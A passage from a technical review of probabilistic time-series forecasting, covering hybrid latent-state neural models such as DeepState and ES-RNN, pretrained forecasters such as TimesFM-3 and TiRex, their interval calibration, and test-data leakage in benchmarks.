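| Tourism, quarterly | 427 | 0.105 / 0.055 | 0.110 / 0.062 | 0.098 / 0.047 |

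On the monthly tourism data, exponential smoothing performed best and DeepState performed worst, behind ARIMA. DeepState's median loss was 48 per cent higher than that of exponential smoothing, even though it had the obvious structure for these data, a trend and a month-of-year component.

DeepAR and DeepState both came from Amazon, and Gasthaus helped develop both, so the comparison is between two in-house models and isn't an independent test. It reports only quantile loss, which mixes sharpness with calibration, and doesn't report coverage. In the public reviews of Rangapuram and colleagues' paper, one reviewer objected that this loss treats every future step separately, although the model's selling point is a distribution over whole trajectories. These scores therefore don't show whether DeepState gives good intervals for a weekly total.

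The same reviewer asked for a simpler baseline, a latent-state model with fixed parameters and no network. Without that baseline, the experiments do not show how much of the gain comes from the LSTM and how much from the seasonal structure.

### Can the network find the right parameters?

To check this, Rangapuram and colleagues generated artificial daily series from a known latent-state model with a weekly pattern. The series fell into five groups that differed in pattern and amount of drift, and the network received only the group's label as a covariate. The network trained on four weeks of each series, with 20, 40 or 140 series per group.

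The estimates improved as the number of series grew, and the network recovered the starting values of the weekly pattern exactly. The observation noise and the spread of the initial state were the hardest parameters to recover. These determine the width of the intervals, so good estimates of the weekly pattern don't guarantee good coverage. The test also favoured DeepState, since the data came from the kind of model it assumes.

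Rangapuram and colleagues call DeepState interpretable because a user can inspect, and even change, the parameters for each series. One reviewer doubted this because the LSTM's mapping from covariates to parameters is as opaque as any other neural network's. Both are partly right. A shop manager can read the level and the season from the state, as in a classical model, but the effects of price, promotion and holiday are combined in the single number b. To find out what the promotion contributes, the manager has to switch off the promotion input and run the network again.

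### Nonlinear states and approximate inference

DeepState keeps its equations linear so that the Kalman filter gives exact answers. Other researchers had already let networks shape the state itself. Rangapuram and colleagues describe three such designs, which differ in how the random state l and the hidden vector h affect each other:

- In a deep Kalman filter, networks compute the mean and variance of today's state from yesterday's state.
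- In a stochastic recurrent network, today's state depends on yesterday's state and on a hidden vector, which itself contains no randomness.
- In a variational recurrent network, the states have no direct link. The hidden vector determines the distribution of today's state, and the value drawn from it then feeds into the next hidden vector.

All three can represent patterns that a linear state can't, such as growth that slows as a product saturates its market. But a normal distribution passed through a curved function is no longer normal, so the Kalman filter does not apply. As Lin and Michailidis explain, the usual solution is to train a second network, the encoder, which looks at the observations and outputs an approximate distribution q for the states. Training then maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

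log p(y) ≥ average over q of log p(y | l) − KL(q, p(l)),

where KL measures how far q is from the distribution that the model gave the states before it saw the data. The bound falls short of the true log-likelihood by the distance between q and the exact posterior.

A small gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood can still distort the intervals. After the sale of 16 units in the shop example, the exact posterior for the level has mean 13.33 and variance 2.22. Suppose an encoder finds the right mean but a variance of 1. The bound is then −4.14, only 0.12 below the true log-likelihood of −4.02. But a 90 per cent interval for the level covers the true value only 73 per cent of the time, and one for the next day's sales covers 87 per cent. Encoders often produce variances that are too small. Lin and Michailidis note that builders commonly restrict q to a diagonal covariance, which treats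 the parts of the state as independent. If the parts are correlated, the best approximation of this kind understates each variance. Training can compensate to some extent by raising the other variances in the model.

In *Learning Interpretable Deep State Space Model for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2019) tested a model with a nonlinear state on week-long forecasts. Its CRPS was 0.58 on electricity and 0.86 on traffic, compared with 0.60 and 0.89 for DeepAR. An improvement of about 3 per cent is small for a model with a second network and 1,000 simulated paths per forecast. Li and colleagues did not report coverage. The model does have the advantage of accepting uncertain covariates, such as a temperature forecast. It draws a different value for each path, so uncertainty about the weather widens the load forecast.

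A compromise is to make only part of the state hard to infer. *Deep Rao-Blackwellised Particle Filters for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) builds on models with a hidden switch between several linear regimes. A particle filter tracks many guesses about the switch, and for each guess a Kalman filter infers the rest of the state exactly. For the shop that sells 0 or 10 units, one regime could stand for days when the café orders and the other for days when it doesn't. One weakness of the basic version, according to the paper, is that the chance of switching cannot depend on the current state or the last observation.

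### Bending the output and keeping the exact filter

De Bézenac, Rangapuram and colleagues (2020), in *Normalizing Kalman Filters for Multivariate Time Series Analysis*, found a way to get distributions that aren't normal without giving up exact inference. They keep DeepState's linear state and pass the result through an invertible network f:

yₜ = f(aₜ′lₜ + noise).

Because f is invertible, the program can convert each observation back and run an ordinary Kalman filter on the converted values. The likelihood needs one correction for how much f stretches or compresses the scale.

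If f is the exponential function and the forecast before conversion is normal with mean 2.3 and standard deviation 0.5, the median of the sales forecast is 10 and the 80 per cent interval runs from 5.3 to 18.9. The interval extends further above the median than below it and never includes negative sales. But an invertible function cannot turn a smooth distribution into one with 60 per cent of its probability at exactly zero, so this method does not suit slow-selling products.

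The network f can also mix the values of many series, which lets the model represent shared shocks. De Bézenac and colleagues therefore scored the forecasts by the CRPS of the sum of all the series. Their comparison includes DeepState, the special case where f changes nothing, and the Kalman variational autoencoder, which has a linear state but needs approximate inference. The scores are averages of three runs.

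| Data | DeepAR | DeepState | Kalman variational autoencoder | Normalizing Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| Solar power | 0.336 | 0.415 | 0.340 | 0.320 |
| Electricity | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.051 | 0.016 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.127 | 0.082 | 0.095 | 0.071 |
| Road traffic | 0.055 | 0.123 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

DeepState did worse than DeepAR on three of the five data sets, and on traffic its score was more than twice DeepAR's. DeepAR also did better in Jung and colleagues' test on shop sales. DeepState's clear wins over DeepAR therefore come mostly from the experiments with a few weeks of history. A linear latent state does not generally improve on a recurrent network with a good output distribution.

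The normalizing Kalman filter did better than DeepState on every dataset except exchange rates, where they tied. A version that applied f to each series separately scored 0.018 on electricity, so most of the gain there came from the more flexible shape. The same version scored 0.405 on solar power, so almost all of that gain came from linking the series. De Bézenac and colleagues could not say whether f or the latent state itself caused the weak result on traffic.

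They also included a multivariate form of exponential smoothing with neither an LSTM nor f, which is close to the baseline that DeepState's reviewer had wanted. It scored 0.88 on electricity, far worse than DeepState's 0.026. But a plain vector autoregression, which predicts each series from the recent values of all of them, scored 0.039. The smoothing model probably failed to fit these data, so we can learn little about the value of the LSTM by comparing it with DeepState.

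The best evidence for a latent state in this study comes from a test with missing data. The researchers randomly deleted between 10 and 90 per cent of the electricity data, both in training and in the history used for forecasts. The normalizing Kalman filter had by far the lowest error, and its error grew more slowly than those of DeepAR and two other models as more data were removed. This is expected from the design, since the filter skips gaps, while an autoregressive network needs some value as input. However, electricity use is very regular, and real gaps are rarely random. The filter also has no exact solution when f mixes the series and only some of them are missing at a given moment, as when one product in a shop is out of stock.

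DeepAR's sample paths carry accumulated prediction errors forward, contrary to de Bézenac and colleagues' further claim that autoregressive networks leave those errors out of their forecast distributions.

The added flexibility makes the model harder to interpret. De Bézenac and colleagues acknowledge that the data no longer determine the parameters of the latent-state part. For example, halving the whole state and doubling it again inside f leaves every forecast unchanged, so the level is no longer in units of sales.

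### Hybrids without a random state in the tests

Deep Factors, the model of Wang and colleagues, splits each series into a shared part and a local part:

series i at time t = wᵢ₁g₁(t) + … + wᵢ₁₀g₁₀(t) + rᵢ(t).

The ten factors g are patterns, such as a weekday cycle or an evening peak, that recurrent networks learn from all the series together. Each series has its own weights w. The local part r is random, and Wang and colleagues describe three choices for it: a latent-state model, a Gaussian process (a distribution over whole curves), or plain noise, with another small network setting its size.

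A theorem motivates the split. If the order in which the series are listed carries no information, their joint distribution can be divided into a shared random series and local series that are independent once the shared one is known. The model makes the shared part deterministic, because a random one would require inference over all the series at once. Its forecast distribution therefore leaves out random shocks that affect all the series together, such as a heatwave that raises everyone's electricity use. DeepAR's forecast distribution leaves them out too.

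With one week of training data, Deep Factors had a median loss of 0.101 for 72-hour electricity forecasts, compared with 0.149 for Prophet and 0.216 for DeepAR. This result is not evidence that the latent state helps, because the tests on real data used the version with plain noise. By its formulas, that version has no state that carries over from hour to hour, so its errors are independent over time and its intervals for totals have the same weakness as DeepTCN's. In another test, Wang and colleagues removed the random part and compared point forecasts. The ten-factor structure still learned from less data than a standard recurrent network of about the same size. Some of the benefit of hybrids on short histories may therefore come from sharing a few simple patterns, whether or not the state is random.

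The most successful hybrid in competition has no random state either. Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, describes the winning entry in the M4 competition. Each series has its own smoothing formulas:

level: lₜ = α(yₜ / sₜ) + (1 − α)lₜ₋₁

season: sₜ₊ₖ = β(yₜ / lₜ) + (1 − β)sₜ,

where K is the number of observations in a seasonal cycle. An LSTM network that many series share receives the recent values after division by level and season, and predicts what remains. The forecast is exp(network output) × level × season. With a level of 100, a seasonal factor of 1.08 and a network output of 0.02, it is 110. Training fits the network's weights together with each series' α, β and initial seasonal factors. The smoothing part mattered because the M4 series came without dates, so a shared network had no calendar from which to learn the seasons.

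Level and season here are calculated deterministically from the data, with no variance attached. The intervals come from separate versions of the network that output a lower and an upper bound directly. According to Uber, where Smyl worked, the competition asked for intervals with 95 per cent coverage. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports that Smyl's point forecasts were nearly 10 per cent more accurate than the benchmark and that the method also gave the most precise prediction intervals of all entries. A hybrid can therefore produce competitive intervals without a random latent state, although a ranking by precision does not give the share of outcomes that fell inside them.

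Smyl also averaged the forecasts of many networks, partly to reduce the effect of uncertain parameters. Averaging makes the forecast steadier, but averaging the interval bounds doesn't widen the interval to account for differences between the networks' forecasts. Smyl, Dudek and Pełka (2021) later adapted the method in *ES-dRNN* to electricity load, which has daily, weekly and yearly cycles, again producing both point forecasts and intervals.

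### Keeping a nonlinear state readable

Wu, Matteson and Wells (2022), in *Interpretable Latent Variables in Deep State Space Models*, tried to make the states of a nonlinear model easier to understand. Networks still determine how the latent variables change over time, but the expected observation is a weighted sum of these variables with fixed weights, so a user can see how much each one adds to the forecast.

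Wu and colleagues also use a shrinkage prior, which pulls latent variables towards zero unless the data call for them. It multiplies each variable by a factor whose square is

c²τ²λ² / (c² + τ²λ²).

The number τ sets the overall shrinkage, λ allows exceptions for individual variables at individual times, and c limits their size. With τ = 0.1 and c = 2, a variable is multiplied by 0.1 when λ = 1 and by 1.96, close to the limit of 2, when λ = 100.

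On the electricity data, the model's absolute error relative to total use was 0.071, compared with 0.079 for DeepAR and 0.082 for DeepState. On the traffic data, the figures were 0.125, 0.178 and 0.185. Readable outputs did not reduce accuracy here, and DeepState again had no advantage over DeepAR. When Wu and colleagues set the smallest half of the latent variables to zero, the error changed by only 4.9 per cent, so a user could concentrate on the larger ones. When a neural network replaced the weighted sum, a variable's size was a less reliable guide to its importance.

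Wu and colleagues also measured coverage, which few papers on these hybrids do, in a simulation with two known latent variables. The 90 per cent intervals contained 88.4 per cent of the observations but only 70.3 per cent of the latent values. The latent intervals therefore missed about three times as often as they should, although the paper presents the result as a success in recovering the latent variables. A manager could trust this model's interval for sales and still be misled by its interval for a latent component. One likely reason for the poor coverage is that the observation depends only on the first variable plus half the second, so the data constrain that sum much better than either variable. An approximate posterior that is too narrow would have the same effect, as in the shop example.

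The model also doesn't assign one latent variable to the trend and another to seasonality, and neural networks control how the variables change. The manager who wants to know what happens if growth stops would first have to find out which variables represent growth.

### Newer models and a confusing name

Researchers are still extending these combinations. *LLM-Integrated Bayesian State Space Models for Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting* (2025) adds a language model so that forecasts can use text as well as numbers. *Deep ZakaiJ* (2026) addresses series that jump as well as drift, and *Diffusion-Driven State Space Models* (2026) combines latent states with diffusion models like the one in TimeGrad.

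In many recent networks called "state space models", the state is a hidden vector like an LSTM's, with no distribution of its own. The survey *Forecast-Then-Optimize Deep Learning Methods* (2025) places DeepState and Deep Factors in one line of development with S4 and Mamba, two network designs for long sequences. S4 and Mamba use the linear state equation, but as Lin and Michailidis point out, their layers only map inputs to outputs and do not model how the data arise. A forecaster built from Mamba layers needs an output distribution and a suitable loss just as much as an LSTM or a TCN does.

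## Does pretraining on other series reduce the need for data and improve calibration?

Pretrained forecasters, which researchers also call time series foundation models, are networks that their developers have already trained on a large, mixed collection of other people's series. This training makes up for short histories, which a hybrid such as DeepState handles with a structure that the modeller chooses.

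### How a pretrained forecaster works

Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, describe TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026. It has about 330 million weights and makes a forecast in four steps:

1. It rescales the recorded history and removes any strong linear trend.
2. It cuts the history into patches of 32 consecutive values and turns each patch into a vector.
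3. Twenty layers of attention combine information from different patches, and from related series if the user supplies any.
4. An output layer gives nine quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9, for each of the next 64 steps, and the program reverses the rescaling.

Google trained TimesFM-3 on more than a trillion values, about 3,000 per weight, from public collections, Wikipedia page views, Google searches and artificial series. DeepAR had only 1.3 values per weight in training on the car parts. TimesFM-3's weights stay the same for every user. A shop with 24 months of sales gives the network just those 24 values, which it reads with the other eight places in the patch treated as missing.

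The training collection works somewhat like the prior in Chapados's hierarchical model, where forecasts for a new store drew on data from stores with longer records. During training, the network learned how series with a similar history usually continue and how widely the outcomes vary. This helps the shop only if its sales behave like some of the series in the collection.

The developer can supply the training data, but the shop still needs its own data to check the forecasts. With 20 independent outcomes, the observed coverage of perfectly calibrated 90 per cent intervals has a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points, so the shop could not reliably tell them from intervals that cover 80 per cent.

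### Four ways to represent uncertainty

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* groups pretrained forecasters by what the network outputs.

| Output | Example | Training loss | How to get a quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density parameters | Moirai 1.1 | negative log-likelihood | from the density or from samples |
| Probabilities of bins | Chronos-T5 | cross-entropy | add up the bins |
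| Quantiles | TiRex | quantile loss | read it off |
| Generated samples | Sundial | flow matching | sort the samples |

Moirai 1.1 extends DeepAR's approach by mixing normal, Student-t, log-normal and negative binomial distributions. Chronos-T5 divides the range of values into 4,096 bins, gives each a probability, draws one and feeds it back to forecast the next step. Like TimeGrad, Sundial starts from random noise, which a network trained by flow matching gradually moves towards a plausible future path.

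TiRex is a pretrained recurrent forecaster. It uses an xLSTM, an extended version of the LSTM, with 35 million weights. During training, its developers hid stretches of consecutive patches so that the network learned to forecast across a gap. For a long forecast, TiRex marks the future steps as missing values instead of feeding its own predictions back in. TinyCast, described earlier, is a pretrained convolutional network.

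All four kinds of output can approximate sales at the shop that sells 0 units with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. Chronos-T5 can put 0.6 in one bin and 0.4 in another, and TiRex can output six quantiles of 0 and three of 10. The outputs differ more for weekly totals. Sundial generates whole paths, so the daily values in each sample can be added to give a weekly total, while TiRex's daily quantiles, like DeepTCN's, don't specify how sales on different days depend on each other.

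### Five pretrained forecasters and two baselines

Adler and colleagues tested Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong, which all output quantiles, on six data sets. They compared these models with ARIMA and with a version of N-BEATS that outputs a distribution. The table shows the probabilistic calibration error (PCE), the average gap between each quantile's stated level and the share of observed values that fell below it, for forecasts up to 64 steps ahead. The last row is a control with pure random noise.

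| Data | Five pretrained models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online reviews, hourly | 0.012–0.015 | 0.061 | 0.176 |
| Walmart sales, daily | 0.031–0.052 | 0.108 | 0.131 |
| Blood glucose, every 5 minutes | 0.031–0.050 | 0.092 | 0.141 |
| Heart rate, every second | 0.048–0.077 | 0.121 | 0.204 |
| New York crime, daily | 0.014–0.035 | 0.103 | 0.168 |
| US patents, monthly | 0.154–0.259 | 0.242 | 0.247 |
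| Random noise | 0.004–0.012 | 0.072 | 0.122 |

The pretrained models had errors near or below 0.05 on every data set except patents, where every method did badly. They were not consistently over- or under-confident. On the other five real data sets, both baselines were under-confident, so their intervals were too wide. On the crime data, averaged over four interval levels, ARIMA's intervals contained 34 percentage points more of the outcomes than stated, and N-BEATS's contained 21 points more.

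ARIMA's intervals on random noise were twice as wide as they should have been, which casts doubt on it as a baseline. The right forecast for noise is the same normal distribution every time, and ARIMA can represent that exactly. The study may have computed ARIMA's quantiles incorrectly. Ebrahim and colleagues used ARIMA from the same software library, and in their simulations its 80 per cent intervals covered 79 per cent of outcomes on average. The pretrained models' errors are low regardless of this comparison, but their large lead over classical methods depends on it.

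Adler and colleagues tested whether the form of the output matters by keeping the body of each pretrained network fixed and training new output layers. Quantiles, a Student-t distribution and a mixture of families performed about equally well. The normal distribution performed worst, with intervals that were consistently too wide.

Occasional large errors can produce this result. Suppose forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1 on 90 per cent of days and 5 on the rest, and the network can't distinguish the two kinds of day. The best-fitting normal distribution has a standard deviation of 1.84, and its 80 per cent interval covers 92 per cent of outcomes.

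Calibration got worse when models had to feed their own forecasts back. For forecasts 256 steps ahead, Adler and colleagues compared two ways of doing this:

- The branching method extends the history with each of the nine quantiles separately, forecasts from all nine versions, and reduces the resulting 81 values per step to nine quantiles.
- The trajectory method draws 100 random paths, as DeepAR does, but draws a whole block of steps at a time.

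Both methods gave overconfident forecasts, though the trajectory method was better calibrated. Both improved when the network forecast longer blocks and so fed values back fewer times. The spread of random paths can still be too narrow, because the model treats the steps within a block as independent and so misses errors that persist from day to day. TiRex and YingLong forecast the whole period without feeding anything back and were usually better calibrated.

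### Fourteen models on 55 data sets

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration* (November 2026) covers more models and uses stricter measures. It tests 14 pretrained forecasters on the short-term tasks of 55 GIFT-Eval data sets, counting different sampling frequencies of the same data separately. The table shows six of the models. The pooled error combines all forecast horizons, while the horizon-wise error separates them. The error in the last column also separates forecasts by the value of the predicted quantile.

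| Model | Output | Pooled error | Horizon-wise error | Also by predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | density | 0.048 | 0.078 | 0.123 |
| TiRex | quantiles | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.116 |
| TabPFN-TS | bins | 0.063 | 0.087 | 0.120 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | quantiles | 0.074 | 0.101 | 0.125 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | bins | 0.102 | 0.124 | 0.149 |
| Sundial | samples | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.196 |

Calibration errors measured separately at each forecast horizon were on average 40 per cent larger than those pooled across horizons. In an extreme case, Moirai-Small forecast hourly traffic speeds in Seattle with a pooled error of 0.008, but for some hours of the day the share of outcomes below a predicted quantile differed from the intended share by up to 38 percentage points. These errors almost cancelled over the 48-hour forecast, so the low pooled error did not mean that the forecast was reliable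 for a particular hour, such as rush hour.

Errors in high and low forecasts can also cancel out. When the same model predicted peaks in air pollution, 27 per cent of outcomes fell below its 0.1 quantile. In the study's other examples, high forecasts were similarly too high and low forecasts too low. Some of the increase in the last column is estimation noise, but the researchers found a significant effect in 65 per cent of the cases they could test.

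Sundial's 80 per cent intervals covered only 40 per cent of outcomes. Drawing 500 paths instead of 100 barely changed its calibration error, so a shortage of samples did not cause the poor coverage. But Sundial was the only sample-generating model in the study, so its failure doesn't show that generating samples is an unsound approach. The two models that use bins also differed considerably in calibration, so the type of output alone does not determine how well calibrated a model is.

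### Why one relabelling map cannot repair opposite errors

A user can correct a pretrained model's quantiles without changing its weights. If 20 per cent of past outcomes fell below the model's 0.1 quantile, the user relabels that value as the 0.2 quantile and takes a lower value as the new 0.1 quantile. Isotonic recalibration does this for all levels while keeping the quantiles in order. Like conformal prediction, it assumes that future errors will resemble past ones.

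For each of the 42 data sets with enough forecasts, the researchers fitted such a map to the earliest 20 per cent of the forecasts and tested it on the later ones. It reduced the pooled error by 37 per cent, but the horizon-wise error by only 19 per cent and the error by predicted value by 15 per cent. In one successful case, the coverage of Chronos-2's 90 per cent intervals for daily Seattle traffic rose from 77 to 91 per cent. Models with large errors in one direction improved most, with pooled error falling by between 51 and 62 per cent for Chronos-T5, Sundial and TimesFM.

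The gap between 37 and 19 per cent arises because the same map is applied to all horizons. Suppose a shop's forecasts are normal distributions that are too wide one day ahead and too narrow 14 days ahead. Sales fall below the predicted 0.9 quantile 98 per cent of the time at one day and 82 per cent of the time at 14 days. The pooled share is exactly 90 per cent, so a map fitted to the pooled data changes nothing at this level. The table shows what happens if the shop tries to correct the forecasts for one of the two horizons.

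| Model quantile used as the 0.9 quantile | Below it, day 1 | Below it, day 14 | Pooled | Average error by day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, unchanged | 98% | 82% | 90% | 8 points |
| 0.96, correct for day 14 | 99.8% | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| 0.79, correct for day 1 | 90% | 72% | 81% | 9 points |

The share rises and falls with the level on both days, so correcting one day makes the other worse. The researchers proved that no single map can bring the horizon-wise error below half of the original difference between the horizon-wise and pooled errors. Here the difference is 8 points, so the horizon-wise error cannot fall below 4.

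The shop could fit a separate map for each horizon, but each map would be fitted to only a fraction of the past forecasts. The early forecasts also have to be representative of the later ones. When the researchers drew the calibration forecasts at random from the whole period, the pooled error fell by 67 per cent instead of 37. A live forecaster can't do this, because some of those outcomes lie in the future.

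### How the two studies fit together

Adler and colleagues conclude that pretrained forecasters are generally well calibrated, while the November study reports widespread miscalibration. Yet TiRex had a similar average pooled error in both studies, 0.056 on the first study's six data sets and 0.050 on the second's 55.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies measure error. Adler and colleagues pooled the forecast horizons for their main results, while the November study also reports errors by horizon and by predicted value. The choice of models matters too, since Adler and colleagues tested neither Sundial nor Chronos-T5, which had the largest errors in the November study. That study has no classical baseline, so it doesn't contradict the finding that pretrained models did better than ARIMA and N-BEATS.

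They agree that long forecasts are less reliable. In the November study, which used 21 data sets with tasks of different lengths, the average horizon-wise error was 0.073 for short tasks and 0.144 for long ones.

Some data sets in the November study contain many zeros, which inflate the calibration error, but the researchers checked that these data sets did not account for their main findings.

### Do short series benefit most?

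Ebrahim and colleagues tested this directly with 7,200 artificial series of 24, 48, 96 or 200 observations from nine known processes. They compared TimesFM-3's forecasts 12 steps ahead with those of automatic ARIMA and AutoETS, a latent-state form of exponential smoothing.

One process was a seasonal exponential smoothing model with a 12-month cycle, so AutoETS could in principle match it exactly. But with 24 months of data, AutoETS had an error of 3.03, compared with 1.15 for TimesFM-3 and 1.14 for repeating the previous year's values. AutoETS did badly because its selection procedure never included a seasonal component when given two cycles of data, even though the researchers had specified the cycle length. A Bayesian modeller could have kept the seasonal component and given it an informative prior.

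TimesFM-3's advantage reversed with more data. On series from a seasonal ARIMA process with at least four cycles, automatic ARIMA's error was 21 to 24 per cent lower than TimesFM-3's. The classical methods were given the length of the cycle and TimesFM-3 was not, but giving it the month as a covariate made its forecasts worse in seven of eight tests.

The benefit is smaller on real series. The researchers forecast 18 months of 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, using the last 24 observations, the last 48, or the full history (median length 281 months). The table gives the scaled absolute error.

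| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 months | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.916 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.929 |
| Average of three classical methods | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.929 |
| AutoETS | 1.129 | 0.996 | 0.966 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.939 |

TiRex had a 6 per cent lower error than the classical average with two years of data, but no advantage with four. Smyl's hybrid, trained on the competition's own series in 2018, scored 0.907 with the full history, better than every pretrained model in the test.

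TimesFM-3's intervals were also well calibrated on average for short artificial series. Its 80 per cent intervals covered between 80 and 83 per cent of outcomes at every length, averaged over the nine processes, whereas the classical methods covered too few outcomes when they had only 24 observations. For individual combinations of process and length, however, TimesFM-3's coverage ranged from 58 to 92 per cent.

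These tests did not include DeepAR, a TCN or a fully Bayesian latent-state model. In Neupane's benchmark of 38 homes, Chronos-2, which was not trained on any of the homes, beat DeepAR on both CRPS and coverage. Pretraining made up for the small number of series there, but Chronos-2's coverage was no better than that of AutoETS fitted to each home.

### When the test data are in the training data

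These models are both trained and tested on public data, so a model's training data may include the values it is tested on. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced 401 data sets through the publications on 22 pretrained models. Only 6 per cent had never appeared in any model's training data. One set of Australian electricity data served as training data for some models and as supposedly unseen test data for others.

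Overlaps are hard to find because collections rename, rescale and resample the same series. *It's TIME* (2026) adds that time series, unlike text, have no readable content that would help a person recognise a copy. *TSFMAudit* (2026) proposes a way to check a trained forecaster for such contamination.

A model can also benefit from related series that cover the test period. Meyer and colleagues trained a small network on seven stock indices and several hundred unrelated series, then used it to forecast the American S&P 500 in 2020, which was not in the training data. In one version, the seven indices ended in December 2019. In the other, they continued through 2020 and so included the Covid-19 crash. Up to the beginning of May, the second version had an average error of about 190 points, compared with 217 for the first. It did better in eight of ten runs, although the seven indices made up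 less than 1 per cent of the training values.

Leakage of this kind could also make intervals look better calibrated than they are. Suppose a model's forecasts have a standard deviation of 8, and its errors have a standard deviation of 8 on a leaked test set but 10 on new data. Its 90 per cent intervals would cover 90 per cent of outcomes in the test set but 81 per cent in new data. Meyer and colleagues measured only point errors, so the size of this effect in real models is unknown.

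Leakage does not always have a visible effect. Moirai 2.0 and YingLong had trained on the Walmart data that Adler and colleagues used, yet they were slightly worse calibrated on it than the three other pretrained models. Those three also had low errors, so leakage can't explain the whole result on that data set.

Forecasting events that haven't happened yet avoids the problem. *Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) scores models on new activity in 400 GitHub projects, such as reported issues and code updates. In the first results, up to February 2026, four pretrained models had better average ranks on the CRPS than all the classical methods. The results were less clear for the median CRPS, which was 1.06 for TimesFM, 2.23 for AutoETS and 2.27 for TiRex, relative to always predicting zero. A score above 1 is worse than predicting zero, so none of the models did well on this measure.

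Ebrahim and colleagues also forecast 101 American economic series for January 2025 to June 2026, a period after the end of TimesFM-3's documented training data. Automatic ARIMA had the lowest average error, at 0.540, compared with 0.556 for TiRex and 0.607 for TimesFM-3, but these differences were not statistically significant. On these series, which had 20 years of monthly history, pretraining did not measurably improve accuracy.

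### Unfamiliar series and rare events

A pretrained network can fail on a pattern that a simple rule handles. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated growth that levels off near a value of 200, as sales do when a market is saturated. With 200 observations, the growth had flattened before the forecast began. Repeating the last value would have worked well, but TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 after 48 steps and Chronos-2's fell to 146. The researchers could not establish why, because nobody can read the reason from the weights.

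It is hard to predict which series pretrained models will forecast poorly. Adler and colleagues included glucose and heart rate because these series lack the daily and weekly rhythms common in training data, yet the pretrained models were fairly well calibrated on both. The models did badly on monthly patent counts, but so did ARIMA and N-BEATS, which had trained on those counts, so a lack of similar series in pretraining may not be the reason.

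Rare events are a problem partly because of how forecasts are reported. Many pretrained models report the median as their point forecast, and the median is zero whenever the probability of a sale is below 50 per cent, so a day with a 1 per cent chance of a sale gets the same forecast as a day with a 49 per cent chance. The nine quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9 help distinguish these two days, but they can't distinguish a 1 per cent chance from a 5 per cent chance, because all nine are zero in both cases.

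Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *When, Not How Much*, tested 12 pretrained models on sparse data such as product sales and taxi pickups. The models ranked the next 64 days or hours by how likely each was to contain an event. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, no model's point forecast beat a simple reference, such as the usual seasonal pattern, by more than 0.031. Using the average of the predicted quantiles instead of the median improved the rankings of most models that report a median.

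The networks contained more information about events than their forecasts showed. Schoess and von Wangenheim kept six of them fixed and trained simple linear models on their internal vectors, using records of when events had occurred. The linear models ranked events better than the networks' own point forecasts in 29 of 30 comparisons. On three of the five data sets, the best linear model also beat decision trees trained directly on the histories. But training the linear models took thousands of labelled examples from similar series, so users who care about rare events still need their own data.
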